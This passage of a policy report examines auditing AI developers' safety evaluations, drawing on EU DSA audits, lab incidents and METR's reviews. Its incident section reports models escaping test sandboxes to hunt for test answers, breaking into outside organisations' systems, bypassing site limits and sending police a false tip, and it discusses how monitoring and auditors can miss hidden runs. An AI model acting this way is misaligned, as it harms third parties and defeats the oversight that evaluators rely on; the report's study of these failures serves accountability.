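The ban on other business resembles the Sarbanes-Oxley rule on consulting but is stricter in one respect, since an audit firm may still sell tax advice to a company it audits. But the signatories do not ask developers to stop choosing or paying evaluators. An ordinary flat-fee contract would satisfy the first condition even if the evaluator knew that the developer might not renew it. The protection against retaliation is supposed to cover this, but the letter does not specify the funding mechanism. Retaliation would also be hard to prove, because a developer can decline to renew for many legitimate reasons. If developers had to pay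 into a common pool and an outside body assigned the evaluators, nobody would need to prove it. The list also has no explicit cooling-off period for evaluators who join a developer.

An AI version of the rule against pay that depends on findings should clearly exempt bonuses for accuracy, like those in Gujarat, which could otherwise look like a breach. Such a bonus depends on whether a second measurement agrees with the first, regardless of which answer the developer would like.

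Some of the signatories work for organisations that would benefit from guaranteed funding and access. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, has a similar interest because she heads a company that sells AI assurance. She objects that September's White House accord on AI calls for independent assessments without defining independence. Her remedies are closer to accounting practice. Assessors would disclose their commercial relationships before starting, use defined criteria and undergo independent quality review, with accreditation where appropriate. Disclosure is easy and worth having, but it would only have informed Enron's investors of Andersen's conflict of interest without removing it.

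### The value of knowing the client

Jaedicke defended Andersen's integrated audit on the grounds that day-to-day involvement was a significant benefit to Enron. Auditors do need to know their clients, even if the argument is easy to dismiss when it comes from Enron's audit committee. An auditor who has spent three years with an AI developer will know which team runs the biology tests, which database omits failed runs and who is often vague about dates. A new auditor may spend the first few months learning how the systems fit together, and a developer could take advantage of that.

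The Gujarat experiment provides little evidence about this drawback. An environmental audit took about three days a year and used standard measurements, so a new auditor had little to learn. Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that assignments longer than a year may be better where auditors have to learn a client's books. Somebody also has to pay for those months of learning, and the cheap audits in Gujarat show the risk of a fee that doesn't cover the work.

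But familiarity can make auditors less critical. Duflo and colleagues cite earlier work arguing that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to remain impartial. Rice and Weber found that companies that had recently changed auditors were more likely to disclose weak controls, which fits this argument, though companies in trouble may also change auditors more often. Three former SEC chairmen testified in favour of making companies change their audit firm regularly. Congress required only the partners to rotate, so the firm keeps both its knowledge of the client and its reason to keep the client happy.

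Auditors' need for experience is a good argument for long engagements, but a much weaker one for letting clients choose their auditors. A regulator could assign an auditor to an AI developer for, say, four years, pay the auditor from a levy and rule out a second term. The auditor would have time to learn the systems and no renewal to seek. The developer could still offer the auditor's staff jobs at the end of the term, so the cooling-off period would have to cover the whole audit team.

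## Audits of large online platforms under the EU Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) governs how online services handle illegal content, advertising, users' complaints and wider risks to society. It requires the largest services to pay outside auditors to report on their compliance with duties that the companies partly define themselves. These services published their first audits in late 2024. The audits are probably the closest working example of what attesting to an AI developer's safety evaluations would involve, and researchers have found many problems with them.

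### The audit rules

Article 37 of the DSA requires a yearly audit of every platform or search engine with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. By 2025 there were 25 such services, according to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026). The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), which sets out the detailed rules, requires reasonable assurance.

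The auditor grades compliance with each duty as positive, positive with comments, or negative. "Positive with comments" still means the platform complied. One negative grade makes the overall opinion negative, much as a single material weakness does under Section 404. An auditor who can't reach reasonable assurance on a duty must explain why. The platform must respond to the auditor's recommendations in a separate report and publish the audit within three months, though it may remove sensitive information.

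The rules entitle the auditor to very wide access. The platform must open its data, documents, computer systems, test environments and premises, make its staff available, and arrange the same access at its subcontractors. It may not influence the auditor's methods or choice of samples.

An auditor may not sell the platform other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before or after the audit, work for it as DSA auditor for more than ten years in a row, or accept a fee that depends on the result. But the platform chooses and pays the auditor, and checks that it meets these conditions. The think tank SNV objected in its consultation response, *Auditing platforms under the DSA*, that the draft rules left unclear how platforms should judge an auditor's independence. The final rules include neither the random assignment of auditors nor the back-checks used in the Gujarat experiment.

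### Two rounds of reports

*What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reports that EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the 19 audits in the first round. EY audited Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, Pinterest and Snapchat, KPMG audited TikTok, and Deloitte audited LinkedIn. X, formerly Twitter, hired FTI Consulting. Of the original 19 services, only X and AliExpress changed auditors for the second round, in late 2025. Four more services published audits for the first time in that round, but Temu and the adult site XNXX had not published theirs by December.

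KPMG, itself one of the auditors, compared the two rounds:

| | 2024 round | 2025 round |
|---|---|---|
| Services with a published audit | 19 | 23 |
| Overall opinion negative | 84% | 83% |
| Individual duties: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Individual duties: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Individual duties: negative | 11% | 6% |

Readers learn very little from the overall opinion, because almost every service receives a negative one. If an audit covered 60 duties and each had an independent 6% chance of a negative grade, only about 2% of services would avoid a negative opinion. Some auditors have added their own finer grades. In the 2025 audit of Google's app store (Google, 2025), the auditor separated partial compliance from outright non-compliance and marked the problems that Google had already fixed.

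The grades for individual duties are more informative, but they may overstate the improvement. The three percentages add up to 100, so they exclude duties on which the auditor reached no conclusion. In 2025, X's new auditor declined to grade at least three duties that had received negative grades in 2024, which removed them from the count without any finding that X had improved.

Auditors' methods also affect the results. The adult site Stripchat received the only fully positive opinion in 2025, while Wikipedia went from no negative grades to the highest share of them. At both services, the auditor graded whole articles of the law, and KPMG applied each grade to every duty in the article, so one problem could count several times.

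### Declining to judge what the Commission is investigating

*Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) found that, in the first round, EY reached no conclusion on 14 of Facebook's duties and KPMG reached none on six of TikTok's. The European Commission, which enforces the DSA against the largest services, was investigating both platforms. EY explained that the investigations might produce significant evidence against Facebook that EY had not seen. An industry group that includes EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO had advised auditors to withhold conclusions in many such cases. Albert suspects that the firms also worried about liability if the Commission later contradicted them.

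The auditors are right that they lack access to some of the evidence. The Commission presumes that material from its investigations should stay confidential (Fabbri, 2026, *What the EU’s X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*), so an auditor can't simply ask to see it. But an auditor never knows everything that others know, and it could still report what it found and disclose that an investigation was under way.

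Holznagel argues that Article 37 does not explicitly permit auditors to skip these duties. The delegated regulation lets an auditor report that it could not reach a conclusion, but it also requires more testing when outside signs of risk create reasonable doubt. Holznagel counts the opening of an investigation as such a sign, and this seems the more sensible reading, so an investigation should lead to more testing.

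Some conclusions were missing for a different reason. Auditors of the fashion retailer Zalando cited insufficient evidence, which is the intended reason for withholding a conclusion.

### Criteria written by the platform

Under the DSA, platforms must handle complaints in a "timely" manner and suspend users who "frequently" post manifestly illegal content, but the law defines neither word. Holznagel found that EY's audit of Facebook usually used the text of the law as its audit criterion and added Facebook's own definition where it had one. Facebook defined "timely" as within 72 hours and "frequently" as at least seven violations in a year, after which it would block the user for 24 hours. EY's contract with Facebook's owner, Meta, ruled out opinions on legal interpretation, and EY's report made Meta responsible for "defining ambiguous terms." Holznagel found no instance in which EY called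 one of Meta's definitions inadequate.

The rules partly encourage auditors to rely on a platform's own benchmarks. Under the delegated regulation, the auditor must define its criteria "on the basis of" information from the platform, including the benchmarks the platform uses to monitor its own compliance. Holznagel reads this as covering only benchmarks compatible with the law, since Article 37 requires an assessment of legal compliance. However, one of the regulation's introductory recitals undercuts that reading. According to the recital, a platform that meets its own benchmark should get a "positive with comments" opinion even if the auditor has remarks about the benchmark. Recitals aren't binding, but a cautious auditor could easily rely on this one.

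An auditor that never decides what a duty requires can miss an obvious failure to meet it. The DSA entitles users to a feed that isn't based on profiling. Campaign groups had complained that Facebook and Instagram offered such a feed but did not keep it on after users chose it. EY, the auditor, did not mention this as a problem, and Holznagel suspects EY had never asked whether the option had to be effective.

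Auditors have reason to be wary of defining the law's vague terms themselves. Two firms might define "timely" differently, and a platform could then pass or fail depending on which firm it hired. Holznagel accepts that audits would become more subjective but considers this an advantage, because regulators, auditors and others would all help work out what the law requires. A more modest approach would be to compare a platform's definition with those of its competitors. Now that the audits are public, an auditor could at least point out, for example, that its client takes three times as long as everyone else.

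The duties whose meaning is least settled are in Articles 34 and 35, which require platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks" to elections, public health, fundamental rights and other interests. In the first round, auditors mostly checked whether the platform had a documented process. For example, platforms must assess the risks of a major new feature before launching it. According to Albert, at least three audits recommended a clearer policy on when to do this but did not say whether any particular feature should have been assessed. In 2025, KPMG found that auditors graded 45% of services "positive with comments" on the main risk-assessment duty and only 5% negative, and reached no conclusion on another 18%.

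### X's audits and the Commission's decision

FTI's report, published as X's *Independent Audit* (2024), was the only one in the first round with negative grades on the systemic-risk duties. Holznagel and Albert both rate it above the other firms' work. FTI gave its conclusions even though the Commission had opened an investigation of X in December 2023, during the audited period.

In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, the first fine under the DSA, for breaching three sets of duties. By then X had replaced FTI as its auditor with BDO, whose audit appeared as *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025).

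| Duty | FTI, 2024 | BDO, 2025 | European Commission, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deceptive design (Article 25(1)) | Negative | No conclusion | Breach |
| Public archive of advertisements (Article 39) | Positive on one part, positive with comments on two | No conclusion | Breach |
| Researchers' access to public data (Article 40(12)) | Positive | No conclusion | Breach |

FTI and the Commission agreed only about deceptive design, and for different reasons. According to SCL's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (2025), the Commission objected to X's blue checkmark because it marks an account as verified although anyone can buy it without a meaningful identity check. In its summary, FTI faults X for having no established procedure for spotting manipulative designs and doesn't mention the checkmark in that finding.

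FTI concluded that the advertising archive contained all the required information, but the Commission found that essential data was missing. FTI also noticed that the archive might be impractical to search and suggested improvements, while the Commission treated the barriers to using it as part of the breach.

FTI also gave X a clean grade on researchers' access to data. But the Commission found that researchers could not independently access the data and that X's application procedure was full of obstacles, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*.

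One case is too few to estimate how often DSA auditors are wrong. X may have changed its archive after FTI's audit, and the Commission could also be mistaken. But FTI's report contains other signs that it accepted weak evidence. FTI needed X's list of blocked targeting terms to check that advertisers could not target people by sensitive traits such as religion. X considered the list legally privileged and showed FTI only a small sample. FTI acknowledged that it could not fully test the process, but still gave X a positive grade "to a high level of assurance." It also described reasonable assurance as a level of comfort "considered adequate given the likely benefits achieved," which is a looser standard than the regulation's "high but not absolute" level.

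X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risks, arguing that the law was still unclear and that FTI's findings might conflict with the Commission's eventual decision. That worry was reasonable in principle, but the Commission was stricter than FTI on the duties it decided in December 2025. The Commission had not yet ruled on X's systemic-risk duties.

Albert suspects that X chose BDO because it could expect BDO to withhold its opinions. The DSA permits a change of auditor, and some other EU audit rules require one from time to time, so the switch doesn't prove a motive. But the switch did remove the critical findings from X's latest audit. BDO reached no conclusion on ten duties under investigation, including all five in the table, because it lacked documents explaining the Commission's concerns. It called its overall opinion "negative" although it had given no negative grades.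 EY was in a similar position with Facebook and Instagram in 2025 and gave no overall opinion, which fits the rules better.

For another 14 duties, such as suspending repeat offenders, X reported that no relevant case had arisen. BDO therefore assessed only the design of X's procedures and could not test whether they worked. At least one of these duties still received "positive with comments," according to X's published response (2025).

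### Lessons for AI evaluations

AI developers write their own safety frameworks and evaluation protocols, so their auditors will also have to start from criteria the client supplies. This is less of a problem if the auditor claims only that the developer followed a protocol, and states that the developer wrote it. It becomes a serious problem if a law requires "adequate" testing and the auditor lets the developer decide what is adequate.

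Publishing the developer's definitions, where it is safe to do so, would help in either case. Outsiders learned about Facebook's 72-hour rule from the audit and could criticise it even though EY had not. Similarly, if an attestation disclosed that "full elicitation" meant three attempts without tools, other researchers could object.

The first attestations of AI evaluations will probably also concentrate on paperwork, since auditors without settled standards have little else to check. A regulator could prevent some of the DSA's problems by deciding in advance what an auditor should do when the developer is under investigation. The Commission had not formally decided this for DSA audits by December 2025, after two rounds of them. Auditors should also have to mark any procedure they could check only on paper. For instance, a developer may never have had to act on its promise to delay a release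 if a model crosses a threshold.

An AI evaluation should be easier to audit than X in some respects. BDO had to consider 75 duties over ten months, and many were open to interpretation. An evaluation claim usually concerns a few weeks of work on one model, and whether the developer tested the model it released is a question of fact. But mistakes in an audit of X are easier to discover, because anyone can open an account and look at the checkmark, and the Commission had the power to investigate X itself. Outsiders can't see a developer's unreported test runs, so a mistaken attestation could stand indefinitely unless a regulator can check those runs.

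## Lab claims about evaluations that proved wrong or could not be checked

Since 2024, AI developers have had to correct, explain or defend claims about their testing or safeguards in at least eleven cases. In the mildest case, Anthropic missed a deadline by three days. In the most serious, models attacked real organisations while the developer believed the models had no internet access. A simple audit test would have caught some of these problems, but other claims were too vague for an auditor to check properly.

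### Late tests and a late report

In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that during the first year of its safety framework it had completed one round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. It judged that the delay posed minimal risk, which seems right. An auditor would have found the lapse by comparing the dates in the evaluation records with the policy's deadline, and would probably have graded it a simple deficiency.

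OpenAI's release of GPT-4o in May 2024 is harder to judge. That July, The Washington Post reported, based partly on employees' accounts, that OpenAI had compressed its tests for catastrophic risks into about a week and had planned the launch party before it knew the results. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, but conceded that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

An auditor could have compared the time stamps on the test runs with the record of the release decision to check whether every required test finished before the decision. But some employees evidently felt that the launch date would hold regardless of what the tests found, and time stamps can't show whether they were right. The auditor would have had to ask the people who approved the release what result would have made them postpone it, and whether anyone had written that down beforehand. The auditor also could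 not have called a week of testing too short unless the protocol set a minimum.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card, the document describing the model and its testing, about three weeks later. Reporters pointed out that Google had promised to publish such reports for major new models. Google answered that the first release was experimental and that it had already done safety testing. Outsiders couldn't check whether the testing had come before the release, but a short attestation from an auditor on release day could have settled the question.

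### A leaderboard score from a different model

When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it advertised a high ranking for one of them, Maverick, on LMArena, a public leaderboard where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The version on the leaderboard was an experimental one that Meta had tuned for conversation. Meta mentioned this in the small print of its announcement, but it released a different version for download. Outside researchers noticed that the two wrote quite differently.

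LMArena changed its rules and said that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised. Meta replied that it experiments with many custom variants. The downloadable version later ranked far lower than the customised one.

The claim concerned the quality of a chatbot's answers, so it put nobody at risk, but a developer could make the same substitution in a safety evaluation. An auditor could catch it by comparing digital fingerprints of the tested and released models' files. The researchers did not need inside access because Meta had published the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The comparison is much less certain when customers can reach a model only through the developer's servers.

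### Test environments that were open to the internet

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. According to Freedman and Hadfield's *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (2026), the models were looking for the answers to the test they were taking. Hugging Face's security team noticed suspicious activity, and OpenAI says it noticed too.

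Two days after the disclosure, Anthropic began searching its own records for anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had reached the internet and gained unauthorized access to three organisations' systems during hacking exercises that an outside partner, Irregular, had helped to run. The models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access. Anthropic believed this, but it was false because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

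The earliest incidents dated from April, so the mistake went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic began the review on July 23, stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day, and had identified the three incidents by July 24. The two organisations it had reached by the time it published had not detected anything themselves.

Anthropic had reported a fourth case by September, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that all four cases arose in evaluations built by the same partner. Meta had disclosed its own testing incident in August.

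An auditor who read a sample of transcripts would almost certainly have missed Anthropic's problem, because only six of the 141,006 runs in its July review led to the break-ins. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had about a 4% chance of including any of the six, and the auditor would have had to read about 55,000 for a 95% chance.

Testing the connection would have taken much less work. An auditor could have tried to load an outside web page from a machine in each test environment, or gotten the same evidence from network logs after the evaluations had finished. Anthropic lists validating the internet connections beforehand and reviewing the network logs more thoroughly among the measures that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely.

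The models got out of OpenAI's environment through a previously unknown software flaw, so an auditor running this test would have found the ordinary routes to the internet closed and passed the environment. Testing the monitoring might have been more useful. For instance, the auditor could stage a harmless escape and measure how long the developer takes to notice.

The test environment falls under the assertion that the tools and effort matched the protocol, one of the seven assertions about an evaluation claim. It is easy to overlook there, and an error in it can spoil the results and endanger other people. If a model finds the answers online, its score may reflect its ability to find them rather than what the test was meant to measure. The protocol should therefore state what the model can connect to, and the auditor should check this separately.

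Irregular's role adds a complication that also arose at Wirecard, where EY relied on the company's Asian partners without an independent report on their controls. A developer that relies on an outside testing company needs such a report on that company's controls, or permission for its own auditor to inspect them. In July, Anthropic promised "more rigorous assurance work with the vendors we rely on."

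### What the developer made of the incidents

Anthropic's factual account of the incidents has held up better than its interpretation. In July, it considered them closer to "a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure," meaning that it attributed them more to the test setup than to the models. In September, it called the models' actions misaligned, though within a narrow scope. It had edited one transcript to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, and the model still took offensive actions.

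An attestation would have covered the July report's dates and number of incidents, but not its diagnosis. An auditor could still have asked what test supported the diagnosis. In July, Anthropic acknowledged that the three incidents were not a controlled comparison and that it needed more testing to be confident about how the models differed.

Anthropic also widened its search. Its August follow-up, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, reported various other misconfigurations in the company's internal test environments. Models had used some of them, but none had led to a break-in elsewhere.

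Anthropic's August risk report relied partly on the company's ability to notice such break-ins. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi objected that Anthropic had missed them until OpenAI's announcement prompted it to look, and asked whether it would notice worse behaviour. That is a fair objection to any argument that relies on monitoring. Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) that Anthropic did raise its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low," citing the recent cybersecurity incidents.

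### Limits that the models got around

In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described further actions Claude had taken on real websites, some run by US government agencies. For example, Claude had submitted a sensitive form when it should not have and had worked around restrictions on data. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the earlier break-ins. It briefed the White House and notified the agencies involved.

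A Claude model sent a local police department a false tip about a homicide, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). The model wrote that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description, and it left the name and contact fields empty.

This time Anthropic seems to have deliberately connected at least some of the evaluations to the web, because it responded by cutting live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). The limits on what the models could do online failed. An auditor who only confirmed that those limits existed would have approved their design. To learn whether they worked, the auditor would have had to try to bypass them or search the logs for models that had.

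According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company also disclosed that a gap in its deployed classifiers, the automated filters that screen for dangerous requests, had gone unnoticed for eleven months. Anthropic then gave itself a less favorable rating than before on the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons.

Accountants routinely test for this kind of failure. An auditor could have sent harmless test requests through each of Anthropic's services every month and checked whether the filters recorded them. A purchasing control that failed for eleven months would probably be a material weakness if large sums passed through it. An auditor's rating of Anthropic's failure would depend on how much traffic the gap exposed and whether other safeguards covered it.

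### An ambiguous clause in OpenAI's framework

In February 2026, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking California's SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. The law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and it prohibits misleading statements about compliance. Under OpenAI's framework, a model with high cybersecurity risk needs special safeguards against misaligned behaviour such as deception or sabotage of safety research. OpenAI had classified GPT-5.3-Codex as high risk, but the Midas Project said the company did not appear to have added those safeguards before the release.

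OpenAI denied any violation, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. It argued that a model needs the extra safeguards only if it also has long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacks this ability. OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intent in the safety report released with the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, had read the same documents and replied that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me." California's Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

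OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* states that the company was treating the model as High in cybersecurity without definitive evidence that it reached the threshold. Someone could also argue that a precautionary rating doesn't trigger every duty that a confirmed one would, although OpenAI's published defence relied on the point about autonomy.

An auditor could have checked when OpenAI adopted its reading of the clause. Emails or minutes showing that OpenAI applied the autonomy condition before the release would support the company's account. If the condition first appeared in the safety report, the auditor would have to disclose that OpenAI clarified its criteria when it needed to meet them. It would have been better to hire an auditor months earlier. Assurance standards require criteria to be understandable, so that auditor should have refused to work with an ambiguous clause, and OpenAI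 would have had to settle the wording before it knew which reading suited the launch.

The claim that the model lacks long-range autonomy would have been harder to attest to. OpenAI relied on proxy tests and the judgment of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, and has said it has no definitive way to measure this ability. An auditor could confirm that staff ran the tests and that the group considered the results, but whether the tests were good proxies is a scientific question. The Midas Project disputes OpenAI's answer because an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led rankings for completing tasks autonomously.

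Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the law lets a company choose its own safety plan and change it as needed. That freedom also makes the law a weaker standard for auditors, since a company could avoid similar disputes by promising less.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic said publicly in its August risk report that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In November, the independent evaluator METR, which had read a private version of the report, published a review questioning this statement.

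The number matters because Anthropic's safety framework sets a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, summarises the threshold in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). By her summary, Anthropic reaches it when it observes or expects AI capabilities to advance at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the cause is plausibly AI automating that research.

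*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private report as less certain than the public one. Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two."

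Suppose a lender can call in a company's loan if the company's debt reaches twice its annual earnings. The finance team's best estimate is 1.97 times earnings, with a real chance that the true figure is above two. The company could truthfully report that it believes the debt is below the limit, but a lender would want to know how close it is, and omitting that would probably count as a misstatement.

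An auditor could have caught the problem in Anthropic's report by tracing the public sentence back to the estimate behind it and asking what the company had left out. This check requires access to the private version but little AI expertise. If developers had to keep evidence that contradicts their conclusions, as auditors must, the doubts about the factor of two would be easy to find.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models the company had on July 15, the report's cut-off date, were low, so it would be wrong to conclude that Anthropic hid a serious danger. METR considers it plausible that those models had crossed the early warning threshold by then, but it did not find that they had. METR also published a separate estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice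 as fast in October as before. Most of the METR team held this view, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. Because the estimate describes October, it can't prove what was true in July.

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the research. That same week, Anthropic said in a filing for prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra compared METR's report with the framework and thought Anthropic had already met it.

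Outsiders can't check much of METR's work either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. When a British parliamentary committee asked about the redactions, Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but could not give the committee the unredacted report. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work."

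### Who found the problems

The table's last column gives a judgment on whether an attestation limited to procedure and truthful reporting, with full access to records, would have caught each problem.

| Case | What was wrong or disputed | Who brought it to light | Would an attestation have caught it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's evaluation schedule, 2024 | Timing | Anthropic | Yes |
| GPT-4o, 2024 | Timing | Press, partly from staff | In part |
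| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 | Timing of the report | Press | Yes, but anyone could see it |
| Llama 4, 2025 | Identity of the model | Outside researchers | Yes |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, 2026 | Compliance with the framework | Midas Project | In part |
| OpenAI's models at Hugging Face, 2026 | Test environment | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Probably not |
| Anthropic's hacking exercises, 2026 | Test environment | Anthropic | Yes |
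| Meta's testing incident, 2026 | Test environment | Meta | Unclear |
| Anthropic's classifier gap, 2026 | Safeguard not working | Anthropic | Yes |
| Claude on real websites, 2026 | Limits on the models' actions | Anthropic | Possibly |
| Anthropic's research speed, 2026 | Conclusion drawn | METR | Yes |

The companies themselves revealed five of the eleven cases. A sixth came to light through both OpenAI and Hugging Face, which OpenAI's models had attacked. Outside researchers and organisations found three, and the press found two. Employees supplied some of the information about GPT-4o, but none of the cases began with an employee's formal public complaint.

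Outsiders mostly found problems visible from outside, such as a missing document or a model that wrote differently from its leaderboard version. METR is the exception, and it needed Anthropic's permission to see the records. Apart from Hugging Face, no outsider detected any of the failures inside test environments. Freedman and Hadfield argue that no independent institution would have discovered the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents if the companies had stayed silent. Freedman runs Fathom, which campaigns for independent verification, but the record supports this claim.

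Five of the eleven cases concern Anthropic, which reported four of them itself. A company that searches its records and publishes the results will always look worse on a list like this than one that does neither, so the count doesn't establish that Anthropic's testing is worse than its competitors'. Companies that disclosed weak financial controls before a restatement faced the same disadvantage compared with companies that had kept quiet. The table also can't show how often developers' claims are wrong, because it leaves out every error that nobody has found or reported.

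*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) objects more broadly to auditing such claims now. It argues that companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. The disputes over autonomy at OpenAI support this objection. But an auditor can check, without a science of AI risk, whether a machine can reach the internet, whether a filter is running or whether two model files are the same.

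Anthropic might have taken much longer to find the break-ins without OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic already had the transcripts, some of them since April, but started the search only after OpenAI published the disclosure.

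## METR's reviews inside AI companies, measured against proposed assurance levels

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has reviewed parts of Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025 and has also made its own assessment of how much AI is speeding up the company's research. These reviews go deeper than most outside work on AI. METR could question Anthropic's "factor of 2" only because Anthropic had let it read the private version of the risk report. How close the reviews come to attestation depends on what METR saw, who could change its text and what it concluded.

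### Four levels of assurance

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for grading audits of AI developers. At higher levels, auditors spend longer, examine more of the company and rely less on what it tells them. Three of the proposal's many co-authors are METR employees.

| Level | Time | Typical access | Problems the auditor can catch | Problems the auditor can miss |
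|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model, with safeguards on and off; written statements from the company | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and paperwork | Gaps between paperwork and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the model's internals; samples of logs; computing and decision records; staff in several departments | Sloppiness; departures from policy; cherry-picked results | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
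| AAL-3, high | Several years | Everything, including internal messages about safety | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Collusion; tampered monitoring systems |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, the hardware itself and short-notice inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden jobs | Entirely new ways of cheating |

Brundage and colleagues placed the best existing practice at AAL-1, which they recommended as a baseline for frontier AI. They recommended AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought AAL-2 could be ready by mid-2026 with some investment, and the top two levels possibly in 2027. Their very rough cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 engagement, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for higher levels.

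At the lowest level, AAL-1, the auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some other fields would not count such work as an audit. Their sample conclusion for AAL-1 is that a three-week test found no evidence that a system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. An evaluator could write that without looking at any of the developer's own tests. Checking whether a developer did what it said starts at AAL-2, where the sample conclusion is that the auditor reproduced the company's evaluations and confirmed that it had followed its release procedure.

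The assertion that the developer reported every relevant run may need far more assurance. An AAL-2 auditor with computing records and sample logs should notice if a developer published only its favourable results and made no effort to hide the rest. A developer that did hide them could well succeed, because AAL-2 auditors assume the company isn't actively deceiving them. An AAL-3 auditor could rule out large secret training runs but might miss a hidden evaluation, which uses far less computing power. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to catch small hidden jobs only at AAL-4, which nobody can yet carry out. Until then, an honest auditor would have to state that it assumes good faith on this point.

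### Compliance reviews and confirmatory assessments

Two other proposals are closer to the accounting model, because the outsider starts from something the developer has written. In *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Homewood and colleagues (2025) propose that an independent party check whether a developer follows its own safety framework. They suggest a minimalist, a more ambitious and a comprehensive answer to each of six questions: who should do the review, what information the reviewers should use, how they should judge compliance, what to publish, how the findings should affect development and release, and when to do the review.

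In a minimalist review, reviewers might read only documents that the company selects and publish one line about the result. In a comprehensive one, they might inspect logs and interview staff, and the company might have to repair any breach before its next release. A company can also combine elements of both, for example by giving reviewers wide access but publishing almost nothing, so readers need separate information about access, publication and required repairs.

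The Frontier Model Forum calls an outside check on how a developer carried out its own evaluation a "confirmatory" assessment. A compliance review also covers whether the right people saw the results and acted on them. Attesting to the claim "we ran our biological-risk evaluations on the final model" would require a confirmatory check of the runs and scores, and a compliance check of the dates and the release decision.

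### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

The first of METR's reviews, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage. Sabotage here means actions by the models themselves that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR drafts with and without its redactions, answered questions in writing and let it interview key staff. METR thought the process came much closer than earlier ones to the scrutiny it wanted, but conceded that its methods would not be reliable if a developer tried to game them.

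METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), published in March, covers the newer Claude Opus 4.6. METR again had an unredacted report and other private material, and found that the evidence was generally clear but that more analysis would help in some places. Anthropic revised its report during the review, so METR (2026) published one review of the February 11 version and another of the March 3 version.

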